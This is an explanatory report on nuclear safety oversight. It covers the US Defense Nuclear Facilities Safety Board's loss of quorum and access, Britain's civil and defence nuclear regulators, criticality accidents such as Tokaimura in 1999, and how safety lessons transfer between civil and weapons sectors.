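The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's oversight of the Department of Energy worked reasonably well for a long time. In 1994 the Board warned that the sudden end of Cold War production had left plutonium in leaking or unsuitable containers, and the department spent years stabilising it. A 1995 recommendation led the department to adopt a common system for planning hazardous work at all its sites. At a planned plutonium plant in South Carolina, the designers assumed that workers would notice a spill or a fire and leave before receiving any dose. GAO reports that the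 Board questioned this assumption, which other plutonium plants did not make.

The Board's advice also has limits, because the department can reject it. In 2012 the Board urged the department to clean up a contaminated building at Savannah River, where a fire could have exposed more than 1,000 workers to very high doses of radiation. ProPublica's *nuclear safety board slams energy department plan to weaken oversight* (2018) reported that the Board still considered the problem unresolved six years later. In 2019 the department rejected a recommendation about tritium at the same site. The Board also had internal problems. In 2017 its chairman privately proposed abolishing it, and in 2018 reviewers found that divisions among its members were damaging the agency.

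### The Board in 2026

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board needs three members to make a formal decision. It fell to two in January 2025, when its chair retired, and to one that October. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) names the remaining member as Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027. By law, the Board can give only informal advice after a year without a quorum, a point it reached in January 2026. The energy secretary was never obliged to follow the Board's recommendations, but he had to explain any refusal in public. That requirement gave the Board most of its power, and it no longer applies.

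The staff have kept working. Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, mentions a continuing review of the plutonium facility at Los Alamos. Their access has shrunk, however. In July 2026 Lee (2026) told Congress that the Department of Energy had explicitly refused eight requests in six months and left many others unanswered, the worst such difficulties in the Board's history. The refusals covered:

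- a regular telephone call in which the weapons sites share safety lessons;
- unedited reports from managers at the Nevada test site and weekly reports from Y-12, a uranium plant in Tennessee;
- meetings and schedules for experiments in Nevada that use plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction;
- the technical reasoning behind permanent exemptions from basic safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads.

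Lee also reported that the staff could not review the electrical testers at Pantex, which have to keep stray current away from nuclear explosives. Weapon designers have worried about stray current since the 1960s, so the dispute concerns a real safety hazard.

The department's officials replied that some documents were for internal use, others concerned decisions not yet made, and some meetings dealt largely with buildings outside the Board's remit. The last reason has some merit, because the Nevada site does much besides defence nuclear work. But the law entitles the Board to whatever information it considers necessary, and if the department removes everything it thinks irrelevant, it is deciding what the Board may see. Department officials had told GAO in 2025 that the vacancies did not affect their daily dealings with the Board.

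The public also sees less. According to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*, the Board stopped posting its inspectors' weekly and monthly reports while it and the department worked out how to review them for sensitive information. In November 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) described the dispute over the Nevada site as ongoing. In its *Virtual Briefing* (2026), the Arms Control Association blames the White House for not nominating members and suspects that a department programme called Project Velocity is meant to weaken safety rules as production rises. The empty seats and the refusals are on record, but the association campaigns on these matters and may be assuming the worst about the programme.

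The NRC has also lost some independence since 2025, but it can still legally refuse a licence. The Board has no such power. It relied on its members, its access and its publications, and within two years it has lost much of all three. Because it depended on the cooperation of the department it oversees, it was always likely to fail when the department had most reason to hurry.

### Britain's two regulators

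Britain took civil regulation further into its weapons programme than the United States did. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, an independent public body, licenses power stations and also Aldermaston and Burghfield, where Britain makes and maintains its warheads. The two sites came under civil licensing in 1997. The office can stop work there and prosecute the operator. In 2018 a judge fined the company that ran both sites £1 million after an electrical accident in which a contractor narrowly escaped serious burns. The fine was for an ordinary industrial hazard, but the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had no power to bring such a case.

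A separate body, the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, covers submarine reactors, nuclear weapons and the naval bases. It belongs to the Ministry of Defence, but not to the part that runs the submarines. It can order defence organisations to stop unsafe work but cannot prosecute them. The ministry published the regulator's yearly reports for about a decade, and in them the regulator repeatedly warned of a shortage of qualified nuclear staff. The ministry stopped publishing the reports in 2017, citing national security.

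| Overseer | Who controls it | Can it stop work? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC (US civil plants) | Independent commission | Yes | Most findings |
| INPO (US civil plants) | The plants' owners | No, but a bad grade costs money | Not the grades |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (US weapons plants) | Independent board, with one member left | No | Regular reports suspended in 2026 |
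| Office for Nuclear Regulation (British civil plants and warhead factories) | Independent public body | Yes | Many findings, fewer for defence sites |
| Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (British submarines and weapons) | Ministry of Defence | Yes | Almost nothing since 2017 |

The jurisdictions of the two British regulators meet at places such as Devonport in Plymouth, where a submarine may pass from a naval base under the defence regulator to a dockyard with a civil licence. The operator may have to satisfy two sets of inspectors for the same reactor.

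In 2025 the government asked a taskforce under John Fingleton, an economist and former head of Britain's competition authority, to review nuclear regulation in both sectors. The taskforce made 47 recommendations in its final report that November. It thought overlapping regulators and excessive caution had helped make Britain one of the most expensive places in the world to build reactors. It proposed merging the defence regulator into the Office for Nuclear Regulation and creating a commission that could take final decisions when several agencies had a say. Within days Keir Starmer's government accepted the recommendations in principle, promising a detailed plan within three months and completion within two years.

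A merger would take the defence regulator out of the ministry whose submarines and weapons it oversees, much as Congress took the regulation of reactors away from the Atomic Energy Commission. It would also pool scarce inspectors. But a civil regulator that takes on responsibility for the deterrent may become more secretive, and may find it harder to insist on a delay when the Navy has few submarines to spare. The taskforce's main purpose was to make projects faster and cheaper, which can conflict with the aim of better oversight. The outcome will depend largely on details such as whether the merged body publishes its findings on defence sites and whether it can prosecute the ministry, as the ministry's contractors can be prosecuted now.

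## Where lessons do not carry over

Some lessons do not spread beyond the organisation that first learned them, even to others doing nearly the same work. Plants that process uranium and plutonium are suitable for studying this problem, because the material behaves the same way whether it is meant for a reactor or a bomb.

### Twenty-two accidents

Workers in these plants dissolve uranium or plutonium to purify it or change its chemical form. If too much of the solution collects in one place, a chain reaction starts. It rarely damages the equipment, but the burst of radiation can kill anyone within about a metre.

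McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues (2000), in *A Review of Criticality Accidents*, describe 22 such accidents, which killed nine people. Three survivors lost limbs.

| Grouped by | Number of accidents |
|---|---|
| Country | Soviet Union and Russia 13, United States 7, Britain 1, Japan 1 |
| Decade | 1950s 6, 1960s 11, 1970s 3, 1980s none, 1990s 2 |
| Type of site | Weapons plants and laboratories 14, other government plants that recovered uranium or plutonium 4, plants that made reactor fuel or recycled its scrap 4 |

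Seven of the 22 known accidental chain reactions at nuclear processing plants happened at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals. All but one of the 22 involved liquids. Water slows neutrons, so a chain reaction needs much less fissile material in solution than as dry metal. Liquids also leak and settle in unexpected places.

From the late 1950s to the mid-1960s, the Soviet Union and the United States each had about one criticality accident a year. The rate then fell by a factor of about ten. Managers had appointed criticality specialists, and engineers had replaced wide tanks with narrow ones, which are safer because more neutrons escape from them. Soviet plants had at first used almost only wide tanks, which raised output, but by 1968 they had replaced more than 95% of them. *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), by the American Nuclear Society's NCSD Education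 Committee, reports no known criticality accident anywhere after 1999.

### Tokaimura

The 1999 accident happened at JCO's plant in Tokaimura, about 70 miles north-east of Tokyo. JCO, a subsidiary of a metals company, mostly processed uranium enriched to 5% or less for ordinary power stations. It occasionally used a small separate building to prepare uranium enriched to 18.8% for an experimental reactor called Joyo.

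JCO's licence limited the workers to 2.4 kilograms of this uranium at a time. They were supposed to dissolve it in a purpose-built vessel and store the solution in tall, narrow columns. The US energy secretary sent three experts to Japan that October, including McLaughlin. Richardson (2000) passed on their account of how the staff had drifted away from the required procedure in *U.S. DOE Trip Report of Visit to Tokyo and Toki-mura, Japan*.

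In 1986 workers began dissolving the uranium in steel buckets, which saved about an hour. The company later included the buckets in its own instructions, which also allowed several batches to build up in the columns. In 1999 three workers stopped using the columns too, because the tap underneath was only ten centimetres above the floor and it was awkward to fill containers from it. They poured the solution through a funnel into a wide tank that was meant for a later step but had a stirrer and was easier to empty.

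The workers poured four batches into the tank on 29 September and two more the next morning. At about 10:35, as they were finishing the seventh, the radiation alarms went off. The tank held more than 16 kilograms of uranium, nearly seven times the limit.

The tank was 45 centimetres across, so its 45 litres of solution stood about 28 centimetres deep. In a column 15 centimetres across, the same solution would have had 1.7 times as much surface for neutrons to escape through. A jacket of cooling water around the tank also reflected some neutrons back into the solution.

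The reaction continued for almost 20 hours and produced 2.5 × 10¹⁸ fissions, releasing about 80 megajoules. The average power was only 1.1 kilowatts, about that of a small electric heater, but the radiation killed the two men at the tank, one after 82 days and the other after 210. The third worker, at a desk a few metres away, survived.

JCO had no plan for such an accident, and neutron detectors had to come from nearby institutes. Workers at a neighbouring lumber yard heard nothing about it until about 3 p.m. The authorities evacuated about 200 residents and told 310,000 people to stay indoors. Teams working in short shifts finally stopped the reaction by draining the water jacket from outside the building, then added boric acid to the tank.

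### What was already known

Almost everything that went wrong at Tokaimura had gone wrong before, much of it at weapons plants.

| Tokaimura, 1999 | Earlier accident |
|---|---|
| The workers had no training in criticality, and the building had no alarm designed to detect it | Both were also true at Mayak in 1953, in the first accident on the list |
| The workers exceeded the limit about seven times over | At Mayak in 1965 an operator did the same, because the laboratory had read him the result for batch 1826 instead of 1726 |
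| They poured solution by hand into a wide tank meant for another purpose | At Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, in 1964 a worker did this with a tank almost exactly as wide, and died two days later |
| The regulator did not know about changes made since 1986 | At Novosibirsk in 1997 the regulator did not know that the plant had changed its criticality limits 13 years earlier |

Wood River Junction was a private plant that recovered uranium from scrap, so the nearest precedent for Japan's civil industry came from outside weapons work.

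Lack of publication explains little of this. The Los Alamos review first came out in 1967, and the 1989 edition described the British accident and all seven American ones, including the one in Rhode Island. The 13 Soviet and Russian cases would have strengthened the warning already in print, but they appeared only in the 2000 edition, which was almost at the printer when the Tokaimura accident happened.

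The Science and Technology Agency, which licensed and regulated JCO, had the authority to forbid the buckets. According to the NRC (2000), company spokesmen told reporters that JCO had not submitted the new procedure because it knew the agency would reject it. But the agency had not inspected the plant since 1992. After a fire and explosion at a nearby nuclear site in 1997, the agency decided that JCO needed no inspection because the company had reported no incidents.

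The failure at JCO was mainly inattention. The licensing review had found "no possibility of criticality accident", so neither the company nor the agency looked for one. The company had also laid off about a third of its staff within the previous year, and two of the three workers had never run this process.

In a book from the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, which campaigns against nuclear power, the critic Jinzaburo Takagi put more blame on the government's position as the industry's biggest stakeholder. That position may explain why the agency was so easily satisfied.

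The IAEA expected the lessons to matter in other countries and other industries. The NRC reviewed the seven root causes that Japanese investigators had identified and concluded for each that its own programme needed no changes. It may have been right, since no similar accident has followed in the United States. But it relied heavily on what American rules required, and Japanese rules had also forbidden what the workers did. The US Energy Department, which runs the weapons plants, re-examined its own sites.

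If a lesson can fail to carry over between two fuel plants with the same physics, it will be harder to transfer between a power station and a missile base.

### Different aims

A power company can nearly always shut down while it investigates an accident, but a missile force has to stay usable under the always/never rule, which requires weapons to always work when ordered and never detonate otherwise. After the 1999 criticality accident at Tokaimura, the Japanese government cancelled JCO's licence. The Joyo experimental reactor needed another source of fuel, but the delay made nobody less safe. When a Titan II missile exploded at Damascus, Arkansas, in 1980, the US Air Force kept the remaining Titans on alert, and it retired the last of them only in 1987.

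Different aims also lead to different ways of designing for safety. Bennett's *A comparison of commercial/industry and nuclear weapons safety concepts* (Sandia, 1996) describes how American industry and weapon designers differ. Industry works to standards. Those written by private bodies mostly cover whether a product is reliable, and those written by governments mostly cover how people will use it. Weapon designers follow federal requirements and agreements between the Departments of Defense and Energy, and they achieve safety through passive features built into the weapon. Bennett found that both groups want to minimise the risk to the public but tend to deal with the gravest hazards in different ways.

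Some lessons do not carry over partly because the hazards differ. *Comparison of radiation safety and nuclear explosive safety disciplines* (1999), a Lawrence Livermore paper, points out that no other industry deliberately puts nuclear material in contact with high explosive. It also describes how Captain William Parsons armed the Hiroshima bomb after take-off because four bombers had crashed and burned at the island base the night before. A power company cannot take the same precaution, because a reactor only works with its fuel inside.

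Sandia has nevertheless tried to generalise its weapons method. *A thematic approach to system safety* describes a process for designing inherently safer systems, which the laboratory developed because standard engineering practice did not give enough assurance for weapons. The process probably suits a device that sits idle for most of its life better than a plant that has a thousand valves and must run every day.

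### Adversaries who react

Safety methods work badly in security mainly because an attacker, unlike a flood, looks for the weakest point in a site's defences. Kirkham and Kuperman (2013), in *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack*, trace how the NRC borrowed one such method in the 1970s. Reactor designers already used the "design basis accident", the worst accident a plant must be able to withstand. The security version is the "design basis threat", the strongest attack that a site's own guards must be able to defeat.

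Safety engineers later added probabilities to their analyses to help decide where to spend money. Security planners cannot easily do the same, because the chance of an attack depends partly on the defences. If a company strengthens one entrance, an attack there becomes less likely and an attack somewhere else more likely, so past frequencies are a poor guide to future attacks.

Some analysts would instead use game theory to decide how to spend money, aiming to reduce the most that an attacker could expect to gain from any target. Kirkham and Kuperman doubt that this would work better. It requires planners to know how much different attackers value different targets, and it usually assumes that attackers know all about the defences, which governments work hard to keep secret.

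Keeping rules stable is another habit that may not carry over. Plant operators want a predictable regulator, which does little harm to protection against earthquakes. Tobey (2021), in *Nuclear safety and security lessons from Chernobyl and Fukushima*, thinks that pursuing such stability probably weakens security, because attackers acquire new tools such as drones. He also warns that a good safety culture may not be enough for good security, though security is impossible without one.

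### The dispute over equal guarding

The NRC, the Energy Department and the Defense Department each set their own design basis threat. As of 2013, two buildings holding the same kind of bomb-grade uranium could face different requirements because different agencies were in charge. In 2007 Congress's auditors recommended a common standard for Energy Department sites and private plants that process this kind of material.

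Kirkham and Kuperman would apply one security standard to weapons, bomb-grade material and power reactors. They argue that the government does not know which target terrorists would choose, or which attack would do the most harm on average. For example, a stolen weapon might never go off, while sabotage of a reactor might succeed.

The NRC holds that sites with more serious potential consequences need more protection, and that no amount of spending can bring the risk to zero. A 1967 rule, written when people worried about attacks from Cuba on plants in Florida, also exempts power companies from defending against enemies of the state. Between the attacks of September 2001 and 2010, the companies spent over $2 billion on extra security. Critics say that the NRC weakened its requirements to spare the industry expense, and that government forces might not arrive in time to compensate for the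 weaker protection.

Kirkham and Kuperman suggest requiring every site to withstand the same threat, with private owners paying up to a limit and the government providing the rest.

The case for equal standards is strong where the material is identical, because it is equally attractive to a thief whichever agency licensed it. The case is weaker for reactors and warheads. Not knowing which target an attacker would prefer is a reason to leave none of them weak, but it does not show that they all need the same protection. The proposal to reduce the risk as far as "available resources" allow would move part of the cost from the power company to the taxpayer, but it does not answer Rod Adams's question about how much security is enough.

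### Secrecy and scarce data

For decades, outsiders could not learn from most of the criticality accidents because they had happened in closed Soviet plants. Russian and American specialists began to share information in the 1990s, and Gennadiy Starodubtsev of Mayak spent two evenings in Los Alamos answering questions about the plant's seven accidents. Even then, McLaughlin and colleagues did not have enough technical detail to model any of the 22 accidents precisely.

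Findings about how uranium behaves in a tank can be published because they are not military secrets. A power company can likewise warn every other operator about a faulty valve. But a weakness in a warhead's firing system is secret for good reason, so a weapons laboratory can tell only people with the right clearance about it.

Weapons engineers also have far less to report than power companies, whose small faults are common enough to count. Brown and Takahashi include a test engineer's comment that nobody can know whether a test reproduces the worst conditions a weapon might face, so engineers have to use their judgement.

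Because serious accidents are so rare, managers may rely on figures that measure something else. Matthews (2005) gave an example in *Nuclear Safety* while a member of the board that oversees the American weapons plants. The rate of injuries serious enough to cause lost working days had fallen by more than half in 12 years. This may not have justified lighter oversight, because the rate before 1990 had been nearly 50% lower than in the early 1990s, so the fall could have come from how people kept the records. The plants also compared less well with the civil nuclear industry than with industry in general.

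Matthews mainly argued that injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. NASA's injury figures showed no sign of trouble before either space shuttle disaster. Radiation caused only four of the 453 accidental deaths in the weapons complex over 61 years, so the total mostly measures ordinary industrial accidents.

### Money, orders and treaties

JCO cut corners to save money, and Soviet and American weapons plants did so to meet production targets. The two pressures had much the same effect. Most of the 22 accidents happened in the peak years of the Cold War, when output seemed to matter most.

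The remedies differ more. A company can lose its licence or have to pay compensation, which JCO expected to total at least $93 million. An air force can dismiss a commander, but a successor takes over the same mission, and the air force will not go bankrupt. Financial penalties therefore have little effect on a military unit. But a general can order every base to change a procedure immediately, while a civil regulator may spend years writing a rule and defending it against objections.

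Treaties widen the gap between the civil and military sectors because they apply mainly to civil activities. Members of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety review each other's safety reports every three years, but the convention covers only civil power plants on land. The convention on used fuel and radioactive waste excludes military material unless a government chooses to include it, and the convention on guarding nuclear material applies to peaceful uses. The main exception is the 1986 convention on early notification of accidents, which covers military reactors if an accident might affect another country. Even under that convention, reporting an accident with a weapon is voluntary.

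No foreign government has a treaty right to question how Mayak or an American warhead plant manages safety. The Convention on Nuclear Safety would not have helped at Tokaimura either, because it covers only power plants and the accident there happened at a fuel factory.

### A test for transfer

Before borrowing a safety lesson, an organisation can ask what the lesson depends on:

- **The physics.** A lesson about how a material behaves holds wherever it behaves the same way, whoever owns the building.
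- **The organisation.** Some lessons need people with particular skills, or with the power to stop work.
- **The incentives.** People must have a reason to follow the lesson when it costs them time, money or a promotion.
- **The available data.** Some lessons work only if mishaps are common enough to show a pattern and open enough for others to study.

Most lessons depend on more than one of these, and a single mismatch can be enough to spoil them.

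Passive safety depends mainly on physics. Narrow vessels transfer completely between weapons plants and fuel factories because their shape helps prevent a chain reaction in both. A warhead's weak link, a part designed to fail in a fire so that the warhead cannot detonate, does not transfer to a reactor, where the part that fails may be one that cools the core. A reactor designer can borrow only the general aim of a machine that stays safe when nobody does anything.

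Passive features also depend on the organisation more than they seem to. JCO had columns with a safe geometry, but they were awkward to use, so the workers bypassed them. At Novosibirsk the tanks had bulged over the years until they were up to 32% thicker inside than designed, and nobody had measured them.

No-blame reporting, in which people can admit mistakes without punishment, depends on people being willing to report and on the reports being shared. McLaughlin and colleagues recommend it in response to at least one fatal accident in which a supervisor improvised to bring a process back within its limits before managers found out. The same reasoning applies to a bomber crew, but a crew member who admits a lapse may lose the certification needed to work with nuclear weapons, so a commander would have to explicitly protect those who report honestly. Secrecy would also keep many reports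 from being shared as widely as power companies share theirs.

The lesson carries over least well to security. Someone who leaves a vault unlocked may have been careless or may have been helping a thief, and investigators cannot promise to overlook it until they know which.

An independent regulator must gain nothing from production, and it needs inspectors who understand the work and visit the sites. Japan's regulator had legal power over JCO but never used it, so copying a licensing law without such inspectors would achieve little.

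With that condition, the lesson transfers well to warhead factories. Their chemical and mechanical work resembles civil work, and they can usually stop for a week without disarming the country. Britain already licenses its warhead factories this way. For weapons on alert, an outside inspector could check procedures and report to ministers or a legislature, but it is much harder to imagine any government letting that inspector take the weapons off alert.
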